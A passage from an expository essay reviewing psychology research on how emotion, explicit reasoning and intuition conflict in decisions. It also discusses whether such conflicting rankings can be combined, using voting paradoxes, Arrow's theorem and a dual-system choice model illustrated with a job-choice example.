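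Imhoff and Schmidt repeated the study in a laboratory with women as well as men, using recordings of erotic or neutral stories. They added questions about risky or improper behaviour unrelated to sex. Arousal raised only the answers about sex, whereas carelessness should have raised both kinds. The effect was similar in women and men.

Imhoff and Schmidt ran two experiments, with 84 and 86 participants. In both, they excluded people whose reported arousal did not fit their group, such as those whom the erotic stories did not arouse. With everyone included, the first result was still just significant, but the second was not (p = 0.11). Excluding people based on their response to the stories can make the groups differ in other ways, so the full-sample results are more reliable. *Love on the Brain*, a study of 91 men and women, also found an effect on sexual decisions, but it was smaller than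 in the original experiment.

There is also evidence that arousal does affect beliefs about risk. In *The Role of Disgust in Male Sexual Decision-Making*, aroused men judged potential partners less likely to have an infection, and this was associated with feeling less disgust towards them. Ariely and Loewenstein asked about general risks, which their participants may have known as textbook facts, whereas these men were judging particular people. So an aroused man may both underestimate the risk and give it less weight, in which case arousal has changed both his ranking and the information he applies it to.

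### Desires and goals in daily life

In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), the psychologist Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues studied how often feelings and goals conflict outside the laboratory. For a week, 205 adults in Germany carried devices that signalled several times a day. At each signal, they reported whether they had a desire, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, and whether they had tried to resist it.

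Participants reported 7,827 desires, including those for food, sleep, leisure and social contact. Slightly more than half did not conflict with any goal, so conflict may be less common in daily life than experiments designed to produce it suggest. People tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on 17% of the desires they resisted and 70% of the rest. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of resistance, because people may mainly resist desires that are inconvenient to satisfy anyway.

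In the snack and arousal experiments, people gave different answers at different times. Hofmann's participants reported a desire and a conflicting goal at the same moment, so a ranking that changes with their state does not fully describe them. But the conflict may only have been between considerations, such as getting some sleep and finishing a report, that a single valuation could weigh.

Hofmann and colleagues also found that people who had recently resisted other desires were less successful at resisting the next one. This fits the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. If the theory were right, a person could give in to temptation at the end of a hard day even though neither her feelings nor her judgement had changed.

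The theory has done badly in replications. A 2010 review of published experiments put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues published a test in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and found an effect of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published a test at 36 sites with 3,531 participants and found an effect of 0.06. FORRT's *Self-Regulatory Strength and Consumers' Relinquishment of Decision Control*, an entry in a register of replications, records a failed 2025 attempt to repeat a depletion study by Usta and Häubl, with desserts as the choice.

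These failures do not directly undermine the cake experiment. Shiv and Fedorikhin's students were still remembering the number when they chose, so they had less attention to spare, which is different from being worn out by earlier effort. Hofmann's finding may also have another explanation, since a day full of temptations could lead people both to resist often and to give in often.

### Moral dilemmas

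Some of the best-known work on feeling and judgement concerns moral judgements rather than personal preferences. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people approve of diverting it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but disapprove of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that the thought of pushing someone triggers an automatic emotional aversion, while approval of sacrificing one person to save five comes from deliberately comparing how many would die. On this theory, people who follow the rule against killing in the footbridge case do so mainly because pushing the man feels wrong.

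In a 2001 study, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered 60 dilemmas, in two experiments with nine participants each. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered up-close, personal harms, such as pushing the man, than impersonal ones. People also took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, as if they had to overcome a feeling first. But in 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the difference in timing came from a few dilemmas in which nearly everybody quickly rejected an appalling act.

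In 2008, Greene and colleagues gave 82 students a distracting task while they considered the dilemmas. The task slowed judgements in favour of sacrificing one person to save more, but not judgements against. This suggests that approval depends more on deliberation than disapproval does. Yet the students approved of the sacrifice about as often with the task as without it.

Larger experiments have not found that people follow rules more when they judge quickly. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) put more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States under time pressure or mental load, and neither affected their answers to trolley dilemmas. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) had people answer once very quickly, while also remembering a pattern, and then again with time to think. Most of those who approved of sacrificing one person in their final answer had already approved in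 their first, so they had not needed deliberation to overcome an impulse to refuse. In Cheung and colleagues' survey, relying more on intuition and emotion was associated with relying less on rules. The link between feeling and following rules is at best small, and it depends on the dilemma and the method. Intuition without strong feeling may explain some refusals to push, as well as the moral judgements that people hold firmly but cannot justify.

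Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence because it can permanently weaken emotions. Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007) compared six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with 12 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The first group had normal intelligence but showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt.

All three groups answered similarly when the harm was impersonal, and all rejected personal harms that served only a selfish purpose. The patients with ventromedial damage were considerably more likely than the other two groups to approve of harm in hard cases, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers will not find and kill everyone in hiding, including the baby. Their answers to the easy cases show that they still knew the ordinary rules against harm and usually followed them.

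These patients may have lost more than the emotional source, so their answers may not show what explicit judgement recommends when no feeling opposes it. Patients with similar damage have been more likely than healthy people to turn down money because the offer was unfair, which looks like an excess of anger. In healthy people, activity in the same brain area tracks the value of snacks and sums of money. The damage may therefore have impaired the patients' ability to combine considerations, in which case the results would be compatible with a single valuation. Alternatively, feelings may carry information, for instance about how terrible it would be to live with having killed a child, and the patients may have judged without it. With only six patients, Koenigs and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

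### When judgement wins and the fear remains

In Shiv and Fedorikhin's experiment, most of the students given a short number to remember chose the fruit salad, although they felt almost as drawn to the real cake as those given a long number. Their judgement determined the choice without removing the attraction. Outside the laboratory, fear often persists in the same way after people decide not to act on it.

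Suppose a man needs a heart valve operation. He has compared the risks with his surgeon and signed the consent form, but on the morning of the operation he is terrified and badly wants to go home. He goes through with it. He still remembers all the facts, so he isn't judging with less information than before. His ranking of the options hasn't changed with his bodily state either, because if a nurse asked him at the height of his fear whether to cancel, he would still say no.

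A defender of a single valuation can reply that fear is one of the operation's drawbacks, which the man has weighed and accepted. People accept a painful injection at the dentist without having two rankings of it. But the man's fear and his judgement may respond to different things. If the surgeon told him that a new technique had halved the risk of dying, he would judge the operation more favourably. If his fear then stayed the same, or faded only when a nurse held his hand, the fear would be hard to describe as part of the same assessment.

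A man who fears surgery on a faulty heart valve, but judges that he should have it, does not necessarily have an emotional preference against it, because a preference compares two options. He might feel great relief when he imagines going home and little when he imagines waking up with a working valve, in which case he emotionally prefers to cancel, against his judgement. Or the thought of dying from the faulty valve might frighten him even more than the surgery does, so that his feelings and judgement agree. In both cases he would tremble on the way to the operating theatre but still go through with the surgery.

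## When intuition disagrees with reasons or with feeling

A man who is terrified on the morning of a heart operation can tell his fear from his judgement. Ruth's sense that C is the right job is harder to classify, because she has no argument for it and it comes with no warm or sinking feeling. It may be a separate source of preference, but it could also be an emotion too faint for her to notice, or the result of reasoning she did years ago and has forgotten.

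### Quiet emotion or fast reasoning

Psychologists often study intuition with groups of three words. Some groups share a link, as cottage, Swiss and cake all go with cheese, while others are picked at random and usually have nothing in common. People can often tell that related words belong together even if they never find the link. *Semantic versus perceptual priming* (Sweklej and Balas, 2024) gives the usual explanation, which is that related words activate one another in memory and so are easier to take in. This ease produces a brief, faint pleasure, which people treat as a sign that the words belong together, so if this explanation is right, this kind of intuition is a mild emotion.

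Sweklej and Balas showed 108 people sets of four words, three of which shared a link, and asked them to pick the odd one out. When people could not name the link, they still picked the odd word 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This rose to 58% if the linking word had flashed up for 80 milliseconds beforehand. Without the flash, people had some information about which words belonged together, but they were no more confident than when all four words were unrelated. The experiment didn't measure pleasure, and it supports the part of the explanation about ease better than the part about emotion.

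Other intuitions may originate in deliberate reasoning. *Reasoning, cognitive control, and moral intuition* (Patterson, Rothstein and Barbey, 2012) gives the example of a smoker trying to quit who deliberately thinks of each cigarette as a "coffin nail", and suggests that with practice this might become automatic. The reasoning can also be someone else's. Epidemiologists and publicists may spend months planning a billboard that shows what smoking does to the lungs, and a passing driver then recoils from cigarettes without having thought about them.

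An intuition that began as reasoning can become a separate source of preference. Suppose Ruth's hunch about C comes from an argument about small firms that she heard at university, and she later learns that the argument was wrong. If the hunch disappears, it was still part of her explicit judgement, but if it stays, it had become independent of the argument.

Intuition is harder to separate from emotion in this way. *What are moral intuitions and why should we care about them* (Allman and Woodward, 2008) argues that many moral intuitions involve brain areas that process emotion, and that people often cannot tell whether an emotion has influenced their response. Ruth's report that she feels nothing much about C is therefore weak evidence that no emotion is involved. The answer probably varies between intuitions. The best evidence that intuition is a third source would be cases where it opposes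 both a person's reasons and her feelings.

### Seven red beans in a hundred

Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict between intuitive and rational processing*, offered people $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean from a bowl. A typical choice was between a bowl with 1 red bean out of 10 and a bowl with 7 out of 100. The small bowl pays 10 cents per draw on average and the large one only 7 cents, but people often chose the large one. Denes-Raj and Epstein report that these people knew the odds were against them, but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. The effect was similar but weaker when drawing a red bean meant losing $1.

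This conflict is clearer than most because people reported both evaluations of the same bowls. Everyone wanted the dollar, however, so the conflict was about the odds and not about what to want. People may also have been paying 3 cents a draw for the fun of seeing more red beans, but those who made more of these choices also reported gambling more in real life, where the habit can be expensive.

Bond (2007), in *How should I think about it*, calls such cases "simultaneous conflicting preferences" and proposes that people settle them partly by considering which way of thinking suits the task. So someone might follow a hunch in a game with jelly beans but ignore an equally strong one when choosing a mortgage.

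Most reasoning experiments don't ask people whether they feel torn, so researchers look for indirect signs. Participants judge only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether it is true. They tend to be slower and less confident when logic and belief point to different answers, even if they then answer wrongly. Many researchers have inferred that people have quick logical intuitions and sense that these conflict with their beliefs.

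Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, doubted that these intuitions are logical. They give the example that all flowers need water and roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since the same reasoning would make humans flowers. Logic and belief conflict in the argument about roses, but both count against the one about humans, so someone with a sense of logic should be less confident about roses than about humans.

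In their first experiment, Kosourikhina and Handley gave 94 students valid arguments and invalid ones with flaws like this. The students' average confidence in their answers, from 0 to 100, was:

| | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Conclusion follows** | 76 | 69 |
| **Conclusion does not follow** | 66 | 72 |

With invalid arguments, students were more confident when logic and belief conflicted, probably because these arguments seem valid at first glance. When the arguments used made-up words and students had only seven seconds to answer, they accepted 66% of the invalid ones and 73% of the valid ones. They may have been following a rule of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that matches the wording of the premises.

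The students seemed to sense a conflict between two quick responses, neither of which was a reliable guide to logic. Other researchers have found similar reversals in versions of the jelly-bean task. Unease about a choice can therefore come from two intuitions that disagree, without any explicit judgement.

### Jams and posters

People who choose the large bowl would do better to follow their reasons, but looking for reasons may worsen people's choices about what they like. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than those who simply rated them. In a second study, with 243 students choosing university courses, analysing reasons again moved choices away from expert opinion.

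Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard, since a student who prefers a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted this objection and instead measured how happy people were with their choices.

In one study, 43 women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each then picked a poster to take home while nobody was watching. Of those who had not given reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had.

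About 25 days later, a researcher phoned the women to ask whether they still had the poster, whether it was on the wall, whether they meant to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On average, those who had given reasons were less satisfied.

Wilson and colleagues think the appeal of the humorous posters was easier to put into words. The women wrote about twice as many reasons for liking these posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely followed those reasons. Once they had the posters at home, the women presumably stopped analysing them and went back to their usual way of judging pictures.

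If this explanation is right, the unhappy women should be those who chose a humorous poster because they had been asked to give reasons. These women were the least satisfied, but the 14 who gave reasons and still chose a painting also seemed less satisfied than the women in the other group who chose one. Giving reasons may have affected satisfaction in some other way, although with groups this small the difference could be chance.

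The experiment doesn't show that reflection in general is harmful. The effect was strongest among women who had taken few art courses, perhaps because the others had reasons that better fitted their first reactions. Wilson and colleagues also note that thinking about a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt preferences in the same way. Ruth risks comparing the jobs on whatever is easiest to state, such as rent and salary, and leaving out whatever draws her to C. Picturing herself in each job instead may be safer.

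The poster study is good evidence of a conflict between stated reasons and a quicker response, but it does not show that this response was intuition rather than emotion. Wilson and colleagues describe the women's first response to the posters as a feeling, and someone who simply enjoys looking at a Monet has an emotional preference for it.

### Choosing a car while doing a puzzle

From 2004 onwards, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued that unconscious thought can handle much more information than conscious thought, so people facing a complicated choice choose better if they take in the facts, do something else for a while, and then decide. News outlets repeated this as practical advice.

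Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested the claim on 399 students in Amsterdam, using the conditions its supporters thought most favourable. The students read 12 facts about each of four cars or four apartments, one fact at a time. The best option had nine desirable features, two others had six and the worst had three. Each student made one choice after thinking it over and another after spending three minutes on a word-search puzzle. They picked the best option 58% of the time after deliberating and 62% after the puzzle, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

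In six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of distracted people picked the best option, compared with 31% of those who deliberated. The advantage of distraction disappeared because people who deliberated did much better this time, while the distracted students in Amsterdam did as well as distracted people had before. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that their results were nearly eight times as likely if distraction has no advantage as if it has the advantage the earlier experiments predicted.

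They also combined 61 comparisons from published studies. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four favoured deliberation and 45 showed no clear difference. The results in favour of distraction came from small studies. The average advantage of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, and it fell to 0.02 after a correction for small studies that researchers had probably left unpublished.

There is no good evidence that distraction helps, but these results do not favour long deliberation either. Students who could think for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average and chose about as well as those who had to think for three minutes. Many may have formed an opinion while still reading the facts.

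The experiment also counted every desirable feature equally, so a student who cared only about the size of the boot could get the car she wanted without picking the "best" one.

### Judgements without reasons

In the experiments on jams and posters, people could give reasons when asked. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reported that people sometimes hold on to a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it. They told people a story about a brother and sister, both college students, who have consensual sex once. The pair use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then challenged every reason people gave for disapproving, usually by pointing out that nobody had come to harm. At first 80% disapproved, and 68% still did at the end. Many said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral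 dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that moral judgements come from intuition and that people look for reasons afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that people had reasons, which the interviewers had dismissed. When they asked 24 students how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, the average answer was 25 out of 100. In a second study, 21 of 28 students disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. At some point, 15 of these 21 agreed that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, yet none of the 21 fully believed that the act would do no harm. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt under pressure, or thought they were supposed to answer as if the story were true.

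In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted people as dumbfounded only if they accepted that the act was harmless and did not think that breaking a moral norm was wrong in itself. Four students qualified. After the researchers interviewed those four about the inconsistencies in their answers, only one still qualified.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, object that these interviews also put pressure on people, this time to be consistent. They add that people can agree with a reason that played no part in their judgement. A man who stays at home because he can't be bothered to go swimming may agree that the beach will be crowded, even though that isn't why he stayed. Of the 110 people in their study, 22 said the siblings did nothing wrong, yet 12 of these 22 also endorsed one of the supposed reasons for condemning what they did.

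McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded people only if they had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it without prompting. Of the 52 who remained, eight said the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. Under Royzman and colleagues' criteria, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded.

Moral dumbfounding probably exists, then, but it is much rarer than Haidt's interviews suggested. Some people may also have had reasons that did not answer the interviewer's question. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often at a loss to justify a judgement of someone's character than a judgement of the harmless act itself.

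The strongest remaining evidence for Haidt's view may be an experiment in which people did a second mental task during the interview. *Moral Dumbfounding* reports that the extra task made them more dumbfounded but did not change their judgements. Finding reasons therefore seems to take mental effort that making the judgement does not. Even someone with good reasons may have made the judgement before thinking of them.

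### When the feeling and the hunch disagree

Psychologists have studied conflicts between intuition and feeling the least, partly because they usually assign both to System 1. The closest research looks at how mood affects judgements about whether words belong together. In 2003, Annette Bolte, Thomas Goschke and Julius Kuhl found that people in a good mood were better at this than people in a neutral mood, while people in a bad mood did no better than chance. In 2018, Carina Remmers and Thea Zander reported that an anxious mood also made people worse at it. These results fit the idea that a faint pleasure guides the judgement, since anxiety could easily mask it, but anxious people may also simply be distracted.

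In these experiments, mood weakened intuition but did not conflict with it. An anxious person who can't tell whether three words go together has no hunch for the anxiety to oppose. In a conflict, the feeling and the intuition are both present, as when an angry poker player wants to call but senses that he is beaten. The participants also did not have to prefer anything.

The Iowa gambling task comes closer to a real choice. A player draws cards from four decks, each of which sometimes produces a loss. In the usual version, two decks pay $100 a card but lose $125 a card on average, and the other two pay $50 but lose $25 on average. The low-paying decks are better by $50 a card, but the player has to learn this by playing.

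In 1997, Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players in a card game began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. Every ten cards or so, the experimenters asked players what they knew and felt about the game. *Emotion-based learning* describes a "hunch" period in which players had conscious but vague impressions of the decks. Patients with damage to an area behind the forehead did not sweat in anticipation and kept choosing the bad decks, in some cases after realising that they were losing money. Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that bodily signals learned from past losses steer people away from bad options, which would mean that a player's hunch begins as an emotion.

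In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland repeated the task with more specific questions and found that players knew enough to choose well much earlier than the original study had suggested. On this reading, the hunch was conscious knowledge that the earlier questions were too vague to bring out. In their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues pointed out that Maia and McClelland had not measured sweating or tested any patients.

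Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured players' sweating and asked them what they knew after every ten cards. They found that better choices followed conscious knowledge and did not depend on a bodily response that distinguished good decks from bad. *Sweating the small stuff*, a meta-analysis, lists several studies in which players sweated more before choosing bad decks, but also one that linked sweating to good decks.

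So the task is no longer good evidence that people choose well before they know anything. But Maia and McClelland also found that players could identify the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Bechara and colleagues suggest that emotion may help people act on what they know, which is different from helping them recognize a bad deck. This would also explain why some patients knowingly kept losing money.

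Two later experiments added an unrelated feeling to the task. In *Performance Under Stress*, unstressed players knew enough about the decks to choose well after the first block of cards, but stressed players did not. Stress apparently kept them from learning, so they had no sound hunch for it to override. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* found that disgust unrelated to the payoffs interfered with people's choices. This is closer to a feeling opposing a hunch, but if players consciously know which decks are good, the disgust may have competed with explicit judgement instead.

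A better test would start with people who already have reliable hunches, such as experienced poker players. The experimenter would make them angry with an opponent, give them too little time to calculate, and ask separately what they wanted to do and whether they thought they were beaten. If anger changed only the first answer, that would be evidence that feeling and intuition are separate sources of preference. Until someone runs this test, the evidence is mainly everyday examples.

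### When an intuition carries information

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a paper on when to trust expert intuition. Kahneman was known for studying its errors and Klein for studying its successes, among firefighters and others, but they agreed that trusting it requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback. Nurses and firefighters often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events usually do not, however experienced they are.

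Allman and Woodward describe one of Klein's cases, in which two nurses were caring for a premature baby. The less experienced nurse had noticed that the baby was rather sluggish and that her temperature had fallen, though it was still in the normal range, and thought the baby was stable. The other nurse took one look and thought the baby "just looked funny". Her skin was mottled and her belly slightly rounded. She was in the early stages of an infection that would probably have killed her without immediate treatment. The experienced nurse had seen many such babies and had learned from tests soon afterwards which were ill.

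Confidence is a much poorer guide. In their second experiment, Sweklej and Balas made words easier to take in by showing them faintly beforehand. People became more confident about which word was the odd one out, but no more accurate.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitions about facts, such as whether a baby is ill or a poker player is beaten. Most experiments on intuition also concern facts, because researchers need a right answer to score responses against. The jelly beans have odds, the word groups have a link and the Iowa decks have an average payoff. Intuitions about what one wants have no such answer, and a person could be excellent at judging poker hands or babies' health and still have poor hunches about which job would suit her.

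People do get some feedback about their own likes. Someone who has bought hundreds of lunches found out within minutes each time whether she enjoyed her choice, so her hunches about lunch may be well trained. Few people have changed jobs more than a handful of times, and it may take them a year to find out whether they chose well. This feedback is also less independent than a blood test. If Wilson and colleagues are right, the women at home were no longer judging the posters by the reasons they had written down, and their later dissatisfaction came from the same quick judgment that the exercise had interrupted, so it could hardly have favoured the reasons.

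Ruth's hunch that C is the right move may be a prediction that her friend's firm will succeed, a sense that she wants this kind of work, or both. To find out, she could imagine that the firm is certain to close within two years. If C then stops seeming right, her hunch was largely a prediction, and she has seen too few new firms succeed or fail to trust it much. If C still seems right, the hunch is mostly about what she wants, and her inexperience with new firms is no reason to dismiss it.

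## Whether three rankings can be combined into one

If Ruth's hunch about C mostly reflects what she wants, she can't dismiss it as a poor forecast. She has three rankings of the jobs (explicit A, B, C; emotional B, C, A; intuitive C, A, B) and can accept only one offer.

### Two against one

Ruth could compare the options two at a time and go with whatever two of her three rankings agree on. Her explicit and intuitive rankings place A above B, her explicit and emotional rankings place B above C, and her emotional and intuitive rankings place C above A. Each comparison has a clear winner, but no option beats both of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in the eighteenth century.

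She could compare two offers and then compare the winner with the third, but whichever offer she leaves until last will win. If she starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B and C, she ends up with A, and if she starts with A and C, she ends up with B.

Circles like this are unusual. Three sources can each rank three offers in six ways, which makes 216 combinations, and only 12 of them, or one in 18, produce a circle. For a circle to occur, each offer has to come first in one ranking, second in another and last in the third. If C came last in Ruth's emotional ranking instead of A, A would beat both other offers. People's feelings, reasons and hunches probably agree more often than chance would predict, so real circles should be rarer than one in 18.

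If Ruth acted on the majority, she would be open to the same money pump as the stamp collector. Suppose she has accepted A, and an agency offers to swap jobs for a small fee. She pays to move from A to C, again to move from C to B, and a third time to move back to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument assumes she can rank packages of a job and a sum of money.

The main reply, which the philosopher Frederic Schick made in 1986, is that Ruth can see where the trades are leading. She knows that if she holds B, she will pay to swap it for A. Trading C for B would therefore leave her with A, which she likes less than C, so she refuses. She makes only the first trade, from A to C, and pays one fee for a job she prefers to the one she started with. Wlodek Rabinowicz later showed that a dealer who keeps renewing an offer after a refusal can still exploit someone who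 plans ahead.

Nobody is offering Ruth a series of trades. Her more immediate problem is that whichever job she takes, two of her three rankings will put another job above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that a circular ranking is defective because it cannot guide a choice. Not every preference has to guide a choice, but Ruth needs hers to because she has to choose a job.

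### Choosing a husband or wife

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) applied the voting paradox to individuals by asking 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time and on separate occasions. X was the most intelligent, followed by Y and then Z. The order for looks was Y, Z, X, and the order for wealth was Z, X, Y.

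Seventeen students (27%) chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each time taking the partner who was ahead on two of the three qualities. If all 62 had chosen at random, about eight would have shown this pattern and about eight the reverse, so carelessness is a poor explanation. May concluded that utility theory cannot describe people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately.

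Three imaginary partners designed to produce a circle are limited evidence for that conclusion. At the 1952 meeting where May presented the experiment, the economist Andreas Papandreou reported a study that appeared to show the opposite. Students chose between packages of tickets, such as three basketball games and one concert against two of each. In at least 704 of 810 tests, their choices were compatible with transitivity. But these packages differed only in the balance between two activities, which left much less room for the kind of circle May found.

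May's students were also weighing three considerations that could all be part of one explicit judgement. The experiment shows that counting considerations can give a person circular preferences, but not that people settle conflicts between feelings, reasons and hunches this way.

### Arrow's theorem within one person

Perhaps Ruth needs a better rule than majority voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and more than one ranking to combine, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

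- The rule works whatever the separate rankings are.
- The combined ranking is complete and transitive.
- If every separate ranking puts one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of any two options depends only on how the separate rankings order those two.
- No single ranking always prevails, whatever the others are.

Majority voting fails the transitivity condition. Another common rule gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Under this rule, Ruth's three jobs tie with three points each. Suppose she then hears that her friend has become difficult to work with, and her emotional ranking changes from B, C, A to B, A, C. A now has four points, B has three and C has two. A has moved ahead of B, although their order is unchanged in all three rankings, so the rule breaks the fourth condition.

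In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied this kind of reasoning to one person who ranks options by several aspects, such as cost and beauty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they proved that no rule satisfying four plausible conditions will always turn such rankings into a complete and transitive overall ranking. A person can therefore rank options coherently on each aspect and still have no coherent overall preference. Their proof was about aspects, but it applies equally to rankings that come from feeling, judgement and intuition.

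Gregory Kavka argued in 1991 that individual choice can be just as problematic as collective choice, because a person's conflicting desires can relate to each other as members of a group do. The conflict can produce a result that satisfies none of them, as when someone torn between working and going out stays home and does neither. Tomasik also compares decisions to elections in the brain.

The comparison between a mind and an electorate has limits. Arrow's last condition, which rules out a dictator, is an obvious requirement for a country but a much less obvious one for a person. If Ruth always followed her explicit judgement, she would satisfy all the other conditions, and there would be nothing obviously wrong with that.

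Equal votes are also harder to justify for rankings than for citizens, because citizens have a claim to equal treatment, whereas there is no similar reason to give a hunch the same weight as a carefully checked comparison of salaries. Ruth's rankings can also influence one another before she decides. A weekend in the distant city might reduce her dread of A, or she might decide that the dread is a good reason to rank A lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes changing one of the rankings among the common ways to deal with a conflict. Another is to treat two options as equal whenever any rankings disagree about them. That would make all of Ruth's jobs equal, and it would let a faint hunch cancel out a strong feeling and a strong reason.

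### Adding up the strengths

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only the order of the options. Economists left out how strongly people prefer one thing to another because they had no agreed way to compare strengths between people. Ruth may be better able to compare strengths, because she experiences all three evaluations herself and can tell that her dread of A is strong and her liking for C is mild.

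Suppose she scores the jobs afresh, giving 10 to the best and 0 to the worst from each source, and then adds up the scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| **Emotional** | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **Intuitive** | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total, equal weights** | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| **Total, explicit counted twice** | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| **Total, emotional counted twice** | 14 | 26 | 18 |
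| **Total, intuitive counted twice** | 18 | 16 | 24 |

With equal weights, B wins because she strongly favours it emotionally and rates it fairly highly when she reasons about it. But the result is sensitive to the weights. A wins if her explicit scores count more than 1.5 times as much as the others, and C wins if her intuitive scores count more than 1.2 times as much.

Any fixed set of weights gives Ruth a coherent ranking of the jobs, because each job has one total and the totals can't form a cycle. She loses this coherence if the weights shift. If the source uppermost in her mind always counts double, each job will come first at some moment, and the agency could charge her for a new job every time her mood changed.

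Ruth therefore needs to fix the weights, which is the same problem as fixing the scales. If she scored her feelings out of 5 instead of 10, the emotional scores would be 0, 5 and 2, and the totals would be 14, 11 and 12. A would win, even though her feelings were the same. The gambles that Ramsey and von Neumann and Morgenstern used can measure the gaps between jobs within each source, but the size of the unit is arbitrary, so they cannot show whether one unit of dread matters as much as one unit of considered judgement.

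Ruth's scores avoid this problem by giving every source the same range, from 0 to 10, but the result then depends on which jobs are on the list. Suppose she receives a fourth offer, D, from a firm that once treated her very badly. Explicitly it is as poor as C, and intuitively as poor as B. Emotionally it is the worst of the four, as far below A as A is below B. To fit D in at 0, she has to raise A's emotional score to 5 and C's to 7. The totals are now 19 for A, 16 for B, 17 for C and 0 for D, so adding a job she would never accept has changed her choice from B to A.

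She could instead ask how much gain in one column would make up for a loss in another. But she has to evaluate that trade-off somehow, and she may give more weight to reasons if she reasons about it, or to feelings if she goes by what feels right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people often weigh conflicting preferences intuitively, which is practical but does little to keep their decisions consistent.

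A psychologist might try to measure the weights. Daw and colleagues did something similar when they estimated that habitual values counted for slightly more than goal-directed ones in their volunteers' choices. If Ruth's brain uses a common currency, her sources may have real relative weights that somebody could discover. But these would be the weights she actually uses, and a person who gives in to every passing fear might reasonably wish hers were different.

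Adding the scores can also count the same thing twice. Ruth may have marked A down in her explicit comparison because she expects to be lonely there. If her dread is a response to the same loneliness, the total counts that loneliness twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding up partial preferences requires strong assumptions about their independence. Ruth's feelings, reasons and hunches are unlikely to meet these assumptions, because all three are responses to the same jobs and affect one another.

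### Letting one source decide at a time

People may not blend their evaluations at all. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, propose a model in which deliberation makes some choices and a quick, automatic system makes the rest. The probability that someone chooses option x is:

P(x) = α × D(x) + (1 − α) × w(x) / W

The number α is the probability that deliberation controls the choice. D(x) is 1 if x is the best available option according to the person's deliberate ranking, and 0 otherwise. The automatic system chooses at random, but is more likely to choose options with a higher weight, w(x), which reflects how attractive, familiar or noticeable they are. W is the sum of the weights of all available options.

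Suppose Ruth's deliberate ranking is A, B, C, deliberation decides 40% of the time, and the automatic weights are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C. If only B and C are available, she chooses B with a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.7, or about 57%. The full set of probabilities is:

| Jobs on offer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 76% | 24% | |
| **A and C** | 62.5% | | 37.5% |
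| **B and C** | | 57% | 43% |
| **All three** | 58% | 12% | 30% |

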